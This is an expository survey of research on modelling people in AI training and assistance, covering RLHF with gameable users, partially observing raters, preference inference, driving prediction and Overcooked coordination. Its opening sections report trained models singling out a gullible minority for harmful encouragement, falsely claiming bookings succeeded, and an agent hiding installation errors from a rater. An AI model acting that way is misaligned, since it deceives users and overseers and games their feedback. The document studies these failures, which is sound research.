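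A small minority of users can matter because a model earns more reward if it treats them differently. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate harmful encouragement +1 and frank advice −1, while the other 98% do the reverse. A model that is frank with everyone averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it rates highly averages 1.00. An A/B test would show the change from 0.96 to 1.00 as a small improvement, and a reviewer who read 50 random conversations with the third model would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

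Personalisation relies on the same ability. VPL and FSPO infer the type of user from a few labels, and Williams and colleagues' model did so from clues in the conversation. Feedback from paid labellers is somewhat safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about who will judge a reply and so can only learn tricks that work on labellers in general.

Safety measures helped less than the researchers expected. In therapy-style conversations, mixing in ordinary safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the training set. The researchers also used a second language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to stop falsely claiming success and instead talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy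 and toxicity often showed little change after training. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

These experiments show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are or how they would rate replies in practice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up for advice on actions was unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience and so rated the assistant highly. They cite work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead real human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o episode adds evidence that real users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, though nobody has reported that GPT-4o singled out gullible people.

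### Raters who see part of the work

The users in the booking task couldn't see the error, so they needn't have been gullible to approve of a booking that had failed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one of its examples, an agent installs software while a person reads the log.

The agent has installed a driver and can now stop or try to install another program. If it tries, it can run the command normally or add `2> /dev/null`, which discards error messages but leaves other output visible. So if the log ends after the driver, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried the next step, failed and hidden the error.

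The analysis represents the rater by a belief $B(\tau\mid o)$, the probability they give to each possible history $\tau$ after seeing the log $o$. They consider only histories that would have produced that log. If $R(\tau)$ is the true return of a history, the log seems to them to be worth

$$\hat R(o)=\sum_{\tau}B(\tau\mid o)\,R(\tau)$$

With enough comparisons, a reward model learns $\hat R$, up to a constant, instead of $R$.

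Suppose, for illustration, that the second program installs correctly half the time. Success is worth 1, a failed installation is worth −2 because it damages the system, and stopping is worth 0. When the log ends after the driver, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid an error, so the rater estimates the log's value as $0.1\times(-2)=-0.2$.

| What the agent does | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
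|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 0 | −0.2 |
| Installs with errors visible | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | −0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4 |

Stopping is the right choice, but an agent trained on this person's ratings will continue and hide the errors. The rater hasn't made any careless mistakes, and more ratings of the same logs would only reinforce the wrong values.

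Making the rater more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because with these numbers no level of suspicion makes stopping look best. A rater who assumes that every short log hides an error would value both ways of installing at −0.5 but stopping now at −2, because stopping produces the same short log as a hidden failure. Showing the rater the agent's commands would fix this, since they could then distinguish stopping from hiding an error. For a chat assistant, this would mean showing users its tool calls in a form they can understand, or checking the outcome with a program.

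### Behaviour alone doesn't reveal goals

In the software example we knew what the rater could see and what they believed, but a company that collects thumbs-up ratings usually knows neither. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to work out both people's goals and their mistakes.

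They describe a person by two things: a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns that reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and slips. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

Suppose a user always gives a thumbs-up to the more flattering of two replies. Four different explanations predict these same ratings. The user may want flattery and rate accordingly. They may want frank advice but find flattery hard to resist in the moment. They may hate flattery but always choose the reply they want least, or they may have no preferences at all and rate out of fixed habit.

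Any reward function can explain any policy, because some planner will always produce that policy from that reward. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This matters in practice because, whatever policy an assistant adopts, there is some possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

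Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, isn't enough to identify what a user wants, even if it seems to count against a planner that always makes the worst choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. Given that description, a few more lines are enough to say that the person wants nothing and simply follows the policy, or that they want to do exactly what they do. These empty explanations are therefore among the shortest available.

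A sensible explanation needs extra information about the person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so an account of someone's planner would have to specify such differences. Preferring simple explanations also doesn't rule out the exact opposite of a sensible one, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

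Parts of this argument are less secure than the basic theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one can invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples suggesting that sensible explanations are more complex, but they present this as a conjecture.

The usual reply is that nobody has to work from behaviour alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often match, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient.

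Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. It rules out a planner that always chooses the worst option, but also a user who wants frank advice and regularly gives in to flattery. A useful assumption has to exclude perverse planners while allowing ordinary mistakes.

In the earlier flattery example, comparisons between answers with the same tone would show how much of A's apparent reward came from flattery. Someone would still have to decide, or ask the rater to reflect on, whether that part should count as something the rater wants or as a mistake. OpenAI had already decided, since the document that sets out how its models should behave discourages sycophancy, but the thumbs-up signal did not reflect that decision.

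The assumptions don't have to be exactly right, as Hong and colleagues showed for choices that respond smoothly to rewards. But their bound depends on the average error in the human model. A company that assumed all its users rated carefully would be wrong about only 2% of the people in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, and the assistant would still learn to single out that 2%.

### People who are still finding out what they want

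The people discussed so far had fixed goals, even if nobody else could work out what they were. But someone using a new kind of assistant may not yet know what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied how a robot can help such a person.

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler facing several slot machines. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option, but the robot decides which one to use. The person sees the payoff and learns from it. The robot sees only the suggestions, so it has to infer the payoffs from what the person suggests next.

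If the person already knows the best option and only slips occasionally, the robot can use the option they have suggested most often. This can fail badly when the person is still learning. Suppose a familiar option succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 80% of the time. The person tries the new option once and it fails, which happens one time in five. If they started with no idea how good it was, they now estimate its success rate at one in three and go back to the familiar option. Because they now suggest the familiar option most often, the robot treats it as their favourite, and neither tries the new one again. A robot designed to account for the person's learning would try the new option a few more times so that the person could form a better estimate.

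In the experiments, simulated people chose between four options for 50 rounds. The researchers used PPO to train a separate robot for each assumption about how the person chooses. The table gives the change in total reward compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes they already know the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the option with the best record, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
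| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that seem good or are still uncertain, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, assuming that the person already knew what they wanted was worse than giving no help. The correct model helped everyone except the near-optimal planner, who had little to gain and did slightly worse. Chan and colleagues attribute that loss to imperfect training of the robot. But it isn't always enough for the robot to know that the person is learning. The person in the first row lost about 2.2 when the robot used the model from either the third or the fourth row.

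The most surprising result is in the second row. Someone who switches after every loss does poorly alone because they keep abandoning the best option. But the robot can infer from their choices exactly what happened in the last round, and use this information to choose well. With the robot's help, this person did almost as well as the near-optimal planner did alone. Across a range of strategies, people whose early choices revealed more about the best option generally did better with assistance (the correlation between how much those choices revealed and the reward missed was −0.82).

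Chan and colleagues used simple programs in place of people, and no choice changed the world, so the effects may differ in size with a real assistant. The mechanism could still affect user ratings. Someone who has only ever received flattering replies may keep approving of them because they haven't found out how useful frank ones can be. A system that treats these ratings as settled preferences will show them few frank replies, so they will have little chance to find out.

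### Richer models of the person

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of people should differ from person to person, take account of the situation and change over time. They acknowledge that researchers keep using simple models because realistic ones are likely to make learning harder. They report that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results. Recent work has more often added one specific feature to the model of the person and tested whether it helps.

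One such feature is what labellers believe about the system they are training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, the chance that a labeller prefers clip $x$ to clip $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(g(x)-g(y))}},\qquad g(x)=\sum_t\gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different score. $A^{\text{belief}}$ measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation, if the agent then carries on as the labeller expects. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how consistent the labeller is.

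A labeller who expects perfect driving will prefer a short road along a cliff to a longer one inland, which is a mistake if the trained car sometimes swerves. Labellers should therefore judge clips by what the agent will be able to do after training, which they can't easily know.

The researchers tested this in a small grid world with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent took random actions at a fixed rate, and simulated labellers assumed either the correct rate or a wrong one. When the agent never acted randomly, labellers who knew this produced an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for labellers who thought half its actions were random. When half its actions were random, labellers who knew this produced −7.4, compared with −8.5 for those who thought none were. With 10% random actions, however, labellers who thought none were random produced the better agent, with a return of 3.1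 compared with 1.5 for those who knew the correct rate.

They then recruited people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Some first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others saw no video beforehand. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The final analysis used 46 from each group, and only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and the group with no video didn't differ significantly from either. The practical advice, which is easy to follow, is to tell labellers about the agent's known limits and show them its current behaviour as training progresses.

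*More Than Irrational* models people who plan sensibly but forget what they have seen. A simulated user starts in a hallway, looks into a room to see which object is there, and then has to walk to the end of a corridor that contains the same object. At every step, each remembered sighting disappears with probability $\theta$. At $\theta=0.4$, a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, so the user looks several times before leaving. At $\theta=0.7$, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At $\theta=1$, the user guesses because looking is pointless.

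An assistant can estimate a user's forgetting rate, $\theta$, by watching what the user does. For each candidate rate, it simulates many versions of what the user might currently remember, then works out what a user with each memory would believe and how likely they would be to take the step the real user took. Rates that predict the user's steps well gain probability. Rates of 0.4 and 0.6 were hard to distinguish at first because they lead to similar behaviour. On average, the error in the estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps.

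The researchers then trained an assistant to use these estimates, penalizing it slightly for reminding users what they had seen and more for telling them where to go. The assistant mostly left users with good memories alone and gave more reminders to moderately forgetful ones. It told the most forgetful users where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder almost immediately.

All of this depended on simulated users who forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed. That assumption allowed it to separate goals from mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from behaviour alone. A real person with an excellent memory might go back to the room because they like to double-check. The assistant would probably infer that they were forgetful and start reminding them of things they already knew.

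## A merging car and three ways to predict the other driver

An assistant that knows exactly what someone wants may still need to predict what they will do, because people don't always take good advice. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a game of one or two moves. Going left at the start earns 0.5 points and ends the game. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. On their own, an inexperienced user goes left at the start and earns 0.5, and would pick at random if they ever reached the second choice.

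Suppose an assistant recommends going right both times. The user follows each recommendation with probability $a$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. With probability $1-a$ they ignore the first recommendation and earn 0.5. With probability $a$ they go right and reach the second choice, where they either follow the advice and earn 1, or pick at random and average 0. Reaching the second choice is therefore worth $a$, and the user's expected score is

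$$V(a)=(1-a)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}+a\cdot a=\frac{1-a}{2}+a^2$$

This is above 0.5 only if $a^2>a/2$, which means $a>0.5$. At $a=0.25$, the worst case, the user gets 0.4375. They would have done better with no advice, because someone who follows the first recommendation and ignores the next faces a choice they can't handle. An assistant that accounted for $a=0.25$ would recommend going left at the start.

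Dieckow and Murena's assistant has to estimate how often the user takes advice, along with what they do when they don't. If $u_t$ is the user's move in situation $s_t$ and $\hat u_t$ is the recommended one, it assumes

$$P(u_t\mid a,\theta)=a\,\mathbf{1}\{u_t=\hat u_t\}+(1-a)\,\pi_\theta(u_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the user's own policy and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the two moves match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant thinks $a$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the user would have made the recommended move half the time anyway. If the user ignores the recommendation, the probability that $a$ is 0.2 rises to 80%. If they make the recommended move, the probability that $a$ is 0.8 rises only to 60%, since they might have made that move without any advice.

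The experiments used a small grid world and only simulated users, who were drawn to some landmarks and avoided others on the way to a target. When users took at most 30% of the advice, the assistant clearly beat one that always recommended the best move, and did as well as one that knew the user's behaviour from the start. Overestimating how often users listened hurt performance most. In another test, where users gradually stopped listening and the assistant could stay silent, it learned to save its recommendations for critical moments.

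How often someone takes advice also depends on the advice. In simulations for *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), users accepted more recommendations over the first five interactions, probably because the assistant's model of them was improving. And people may turn down a good proposal because they can't check it, as a programmer might with a sweeping rewrite of their code. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, write the chance of acceptance as

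$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much the proposal would improve things for the user, $d$ is how far it is from what they have now, and $g$ converts that distance into difficulty. The parameter $\rho$ sets how much difficulty deters the user, and $\kappa$ sets how decisively they respond. In one of the paper's illustrations, $\Delta V=d$, $g(d)=d^2$, $\kappa=1$ and $\rho=0.5$. The user then accepts half of all proposals at distance 2 and 18% at distance 3. But a response at distance 3 carries about three times as much Fisher information about $\rho$, which means it better distinguishes nearby values of $\rho$. An assistant that makes only proposals it expects the user to accept will therefore be slow to learn what the user can evaluate.

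### Merging ahead of another car

On a road, another driver's next move depends partly on what the robot does, and Swamy and colleagues designed their driving task around this. A robot car is in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A second car, driven by a simulated driver, starts behind the robot in the middle or left lane. The robot can let the other car pass and merge behind it, or move into the left lane first so that the driver slows down to make room. Going first gets the robot further along the road and earns more reward.

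The simulated driver plans five steps ahead and balances five goals: keeping its distance from other cars, staying clear of the lane edges, moving forward, avoiding harsh acceleration and turning, and staying on the road. It also knows the robot's plan, which the researchers admit is a very strong assumption.

The goal-based, or theory-of-mind, model assumes that the driver responds to a robot plan $\mathbf{u}_R$ with the plan $\mathbf{u}_H$ that maximises a weighted sum of these concerns:

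$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H}\sum_t\theta^\top\phi(x_t,\mathbf{u}_H,\mathbf{u}_R)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of both cars, $\phi$ lists the five concerns as numbers and $\theta$ holds their weights. The robot learns the weights from recorded driving by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to reward. The robot then chooses the plan that is best for itself, given how it expects the driver to respond. It carries out the first step, looks at what the driver did, and plans again.

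The second method replaces the assumed goal with a neural network that predicts the driver's plan from both cars' recent movements and the robot's own plan. The robot plans as before. Both human models were first trained on recordings of the driver alone on the road, which included ordinary driving but no reactions to a car that cuts in. The third method is PPO, which uses no human model.

| Method | Additional data | Result |
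|---|---|---|
| Goal-based model | Recordings of the driver near a car at constant speed | Merged ahead even before using these data, then improved |
| Neural predictor | The same kind of recordings | Did not learn to merge ahead |
| Neural predictor | Its own attempts, with repeated retraining | Did not learn to merge ahead |
| Neural predictor | Its own attempts, plus drives by a robot that knew the driver's true behaviour | Matched the goal-based model with about ten times the data |
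| PPO | Its own trial and error | Never came close, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The predictor in the fourth row may not fully match the goal-based model. According to the main text, it performed as well as that model, but according to a caption, it waited, on average, for the other car to pass.

PPO's result doesn't isolate the value of a human model, because PPO also had to learn how the cars move, which the other methods knew, and it couldn't plan ahead. Merging needs precise steering, and the random variation PPO uses to explore may have made a successful merge hard to find. The researchers also used default settings and acknowledge that more data-efficient algorithms exist. A version of PPO with better exploration might have narrowed the gap with the other methods.

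### Why the neural predictor stayed behind

Before they had any data on the driver reacting to another car, the two human models made very similar predictions. They differed in how those predictions changed when the robot changed its plan. The planner relies on those changes because it improves a plan by making small adjustments and keeping those that increase the expected reward.

The neural network had trained only on a driver with no other cars nearby, so its forecast hardly depended on what the robot did. If the robot considered moving left, the network still predicted that the other car would keep the same speed, so waiting looked better. The goal-based model had learned from the same data, but it had a built-in assumption that drivers avoid other cars. It therefore predicted that the other driver would slow down if the robot moved in front.

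This head start depended partly on luck. Watching a driver alone on a road doesn't reveal how much they mind being close to another car, and the training happened to leave that weight above zero. Swamy and colleagues say the goal-based model could have got stuck in the same way with a different starting point and recordings that showed no reaction to other cars.

More recordings didn't help the predictor because they showed drivers reacting only mildly to a nearby car at constant speed, and the network couldn't extrapolate from that to a driver who brakes hard for a merging car. Collecting data from the robot's own driving didn't help either. The network predicted that the other driver wouldn't make room, so the robot waited and the driver passed it. Retraining on those data barely changed the forecast.

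The extra drives in the table's fourth row broke this cycle by giving the network examples of what happens when a robot does merge ahead. But producing them required a robot that could already predict exactly how the driver would respond, which a real project wouldn't have. Such a project might instead record people merging in front of each other, if its robot should drive much as people do in that situation.

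### Wrong predictions that led to better driving

This first comparison was the best possible case for the goal-based model, because it had the same structure as the simulated driver and only the weights were unknown. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways without building the changes into the model. Some drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead, or swerved as soon as a car began turning towards their lane. Others stopped when a car came close behind them, and an aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot.

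The goal-based model did better at first with all of these drivers. With enough of the right data, the neural predictor matched it in most cases but never did better. One reason is that several of the changes made the driver slower, so the merge was easy even with a poor forecast.

The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, and the robot earned more reward because of the mistake. The robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead. Suppose that, over those steps, waiting earns a reward of 3 and merging ahead of the aggressive driver earns 2. Afterwards, the open road earns the robot 10 more if it has merged but only 4 more if it has waited. With an accurate forecast, the short-sighted planner chooses to wait, for a total of 7. With a forecast that the driver will yield, merging might appear to earn 4 over those steps, so the robot merges and earns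 a total of 12.

Two errors cancelled out here, but Swamy and colleagues expect that in other tasks a wrong goal-based model could combine badly with a short-sighted planner. They also expect that a neural predictor would usually do better once it had enough data. The reward in their simulation favoured an aggressive merge, but on a real road, cutting in front of someone who brakes less than expected could easily cause a crash.

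The choice of task also affects how useful a human model appears. In an earlier version, the robot drove up behind someone to get them to change lanes, and almost any forecast led to the right plan. The researchers redesigned the task so that predicting the driver's reaction would matter more. The goal-based model's tenfold advantage in data comes from this one redesigned task, which was simulated.

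The researchers also trained both models on the original driver and tested them with the changed ones. The goal-based model generally did better. The neural network made poor forecasts for drivers who were slower than any in the training data, while the goal-based model's forecasts still led the robot to merge.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested the link between prediction and planning on recorded traffic. They paired several predictors with two planners in 50 scenes where cars or pedestrians had to respond to each other. One planner uses only the most likely forecast, while the other keeps a contingency plan for each of several forecasts. They scored the driving from 0 to 1 on a combination of safety, progress and comfort.

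| Predictor | Average error of its best forecast | Score, most likely forecast only | Score, with contingency plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded future itself | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer (the most accurate network) | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR-Mini (a reduced network) | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot (a small network) | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Physics only, ignoring the road and other traffic | At least 1.52 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

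With the simpler planner, the crude physics-based forecast did better than the most accurate network. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest this was because Autobot's forecasts jumped around from one moment to the next, so the car kept changing its plan. The planner mattered more than the forecasts. A car with contingency plans and Wayformer's imperfect forecasts scored higher than one with the simpler planner and perfect knowledge of the future.

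With only 50 scenes, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested two other planners and also found a large gap between accuracy on recorded data and driving performance. The accuracy figures and driving scores in *Closing the Loop* don't measure the skill that Swamy and colleagues' robot needed, because the other cars in its scenes replayed their recorded movements and never slowed down to let the robot in.

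### Comparisons with real drivers

Swamy and colleagues' experiments involved no real drivers. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested a similar goal-based model against real driving. They rebuilt the model from earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues, which Swamy and colleagues had also drawn on, and tried to fit it to 5,581 moves into the left lane that drones had filmed on German motorways. The fitting procedure found no weights for 41% of these. They then put each of the 3,279 fitted models back into the scene it was fitted to and gave it the exact future path of every other car.

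Even so, only 40.2% changed lanes as the human had done. Another 18.1% stayed in their lane, 26.7% collided with another vehicle and 15.0% drove off the road.

The collisions show how a wrong assumption about people can distort what a model learns from them. This model measured danger by the distance between cars. But people often change lanes close to another car, which is fairly safe if both are going at similar speeds. The model could fit this behavior only by giving collision avoidance a low weight, as if the driver hardly minded crashing. With that weight, changing lanes scored slightly worse than staying put because it brought the model's car closer to the one beside it. The model stayed in its lane and ran into the vehicle ahead. More recordings might refine the weights but wouldn't change how the model measures danger. Siebinga and colleagues recommend using the time left before a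 collision instead of distance.

The test was harsh in some ways. Each model learned from a single lane change and planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which makes the benefit of overtaking hard to account for. The test also didn't measure how these errors would affect a robot car that used the forecasts. That effect can be hard to guess, as Swamy and colleagues' aggressive driver shows.

A better choice of features seems to help. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used the same collection of recordings to predict cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a tight gap and forces the car behind to react. The model treats the two drivers as players who each usually choose the better option, given what the other is likely to do. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to two people. Song compared several versions with different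 features. In the version whose predictions were most often right, 51% of the predicted cut-ins took place. A different version predicted the largest share of the cut-ins that occurred, 49%. In an earlier game model with rewards based on physics instead of learned from drivers, only 4.4% of predicted cut-ins took place.

That earlier model was built for lane changes in general, so the comparison rather favors the new one. Song also didn't compare the new model with a neural predictor, so we can't confirm the tenfold saving in data from this study. Missing half of all cut-ins would be a serious weakness in a car that relied on these forecasts alone.

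General-purpose language models offer a way to predict drivers without driving data from the task. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro control two cars approaching a merge where neither had right of way, and compared the results with 962 simulator trials in which pairs of people did the same. Like people, both models were more likely to go first when they were on course to arrive first. But for a given expected lead at the merge, people were less likely to go first if they were in the faster car, while Gemini was more likely to, and o3 showed no clear effect of speed.

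Gemini's average gap between the cars at the merge was 3.84 metres, almost exactly the human average of 3.85, so anyone who checked only the average gap would choose Gemini. But it crashed in 25% of trials, compared with about 3% for people. o3 never crashed, but it left an average gap of 9.28 metres, so a robot that practised against it would learn to expect far more room than people give.

PPO's need for data matters less when simulating driving takes little compute. Researchers now train driving policies through self-play, in which a car practises among copies of itself. According to *SPACeR* (2025), this can produce robust drivers at large scale, but their behaviour diverges from people's. The copies in effect serve as the human model, and they may cooperate more than real drivers do. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained without human driving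 data on a map of Tartu, in Estonia. They negotiated junctions without collisions in specially constructed scenarios, but in benchmark tests they relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

A small amount of human data may correct much of this. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) added 30 minutes of human driving to self-play to pull the policies towards what people do. They report using 2,500 times less human data than comparable imitation methods, and training in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The resulting policies coordinated with recordings of human drivers that they hadn't trained on. However, recorded drivers can't react to a robot merging in front of them, either by braking or by refusing to.

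## Overcooked and partners trained with and without human data

An assistant can practise with a network trained to imitate people instead of with a recording. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, which earns both players 20 points. At each step a cook can move one square, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen and the scoring is fixed, so the AI cook only has to predict what its partner will do.

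The researchers designed five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. Coordination Ring is a loop where the cooks block each other if they go in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit is another loop, where passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

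### Habits that only copies share

Self-play had already produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. In these games, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does at least as well as it expected when the opponent makes a mistake. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. But when both players share the reward, an agent that expects a perfect partner may choose a move that should earn 8 points and get only 1, because the partner didn't act as expected.

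Self-play also doesn't reward agents for learning to adapt to their partners. Suppose two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen deliver five soups if they travel the same way round, and two if they keep meeting head-on. Two copies of an agent that always goes clockwise deliver five. An agent that first watches which way its partner goes loses a little time, so two copies deliver, say, 4.5 on average, and self-play favours the agent that doesn't watch. With a person who goes each way half the time, the agent that always goes clockwise averages 3.5 soups, and the one that watches still averages 4.5.

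"Always go clockwise" is a *convention*, an arbitrary choice that works as long as both players make it. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep colliding with people in Coordination Ring until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, these agents used only the top pot, so they waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. Training three agents together didn't help much, probably because agents that practise together tend to settle on the same conventions.

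*PopGen* (2026) includes a more extreme case, in which agents played with an artificial partner that plated and served soup but never fetched onions. Over 50 games, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot, while an agent trained with a more varied set of partners put in about five per game.

### Practising with a cloned person

Carroll and colleagues built their human model from recordings of pairs of online workers playing together. After removing unfinished games and very weak ones, they kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long, or three minutes at the speed of their later study. They used behaviour cloning on half the games to make a partner for training, and on the other half to make a second clone, the proxy, for testing. Each clone therefore learned from less than half an hour of play in its kitchen. The clones sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so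 the researchers made them take a random action whenever they got stuck.

They then trained an agent with PPO to score well alongside the first clone. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start let the clone do the cooking and never learned to play well, so they usually began with self-play and introduced the clone gradually.

The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match a plain clone. The PPO agent trained with the first clone did much better with the proxy, though it still fell short of an agent trained with the proxy. This test favours the agent trained with the first clone, because the proxy was also a clone, the same kind of network trained on games from the same group of people.

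Planning was more sensitive to errors in the human model. In the two kitchens where planning was feasible, a planner that knew exactly what the proxy would do performed well. A planner that relied on the first clone's predictions often got little or no reward with the proxy, because the two cooks got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Neither made random moves that could have broken the loop.

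Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the self-play and jointly trained agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of the two in the others. Carroll and colleagues suspect it did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the clones there were very poor models of people. In some kitchens, people scored significantly higher with this agent than pairs of people did.

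Over all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play). But the researchers had excluded 41 games, including many in which people seemed more interested in obstructing the agent than in cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), although the advantage over the jointly trained agents remained.

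The benefit was also smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy couldn't do. The agent trained with the clone couldn't exploit people's ability to adapt, because the clone never adapted to it.

### Variety instead of human data

Perhaps an agent mainly needs varied partners, whether or not they imitate people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using fictitious co-play (FCP). They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play. Each started with different random settings, so some could learn to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. They saved three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. A new agent then practised with all 96. These partners had stopped learning, so the new agent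 had to adapt to them.

FCP agents did much worse if they had practised only with fully trained partners, without the weaker ones. Their average fell from 10.6 soups per game to 4.7 with a cloned human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. People also spend much of the game standing still, which self-play agents rarely encounter in training.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. They delivered more soups with FCP agents than with agents trained by self-play, in a jointly trained population, or with a model that imitated human play (p < 0.001 in each case). They also preferred FCP agents to all the others, though the preference over agents trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

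This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without any human data, but weaker evidence that human data adds little, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen. They report that their clones performed better than Carroll and colleagues' in three kitchens and worse in the other two.

FCP partners vary in skill and habits, but they all train for the same score, and a person may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who disliked onions and was trying to make tomato soup. The FCP agent didn't adapt to this and produced soups that mixed onions and tomatoes, which were worth nothing. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and could produce poor partners if that reward doesn't match how people approach the task. They also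 warn that a more complicated game might need an unrealistically large number of partners.

Other methods try to make each training partner more useful. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which looks for agents that play well with copies of themselves but badly with one another, so that each is likely to have a different convention. In a study with 25 people in Coordination Ring, only CoMeDi's agent scored significantly higher with them than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). The participants followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned only one would have failed with some of them.

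### Invented partners and a few human games

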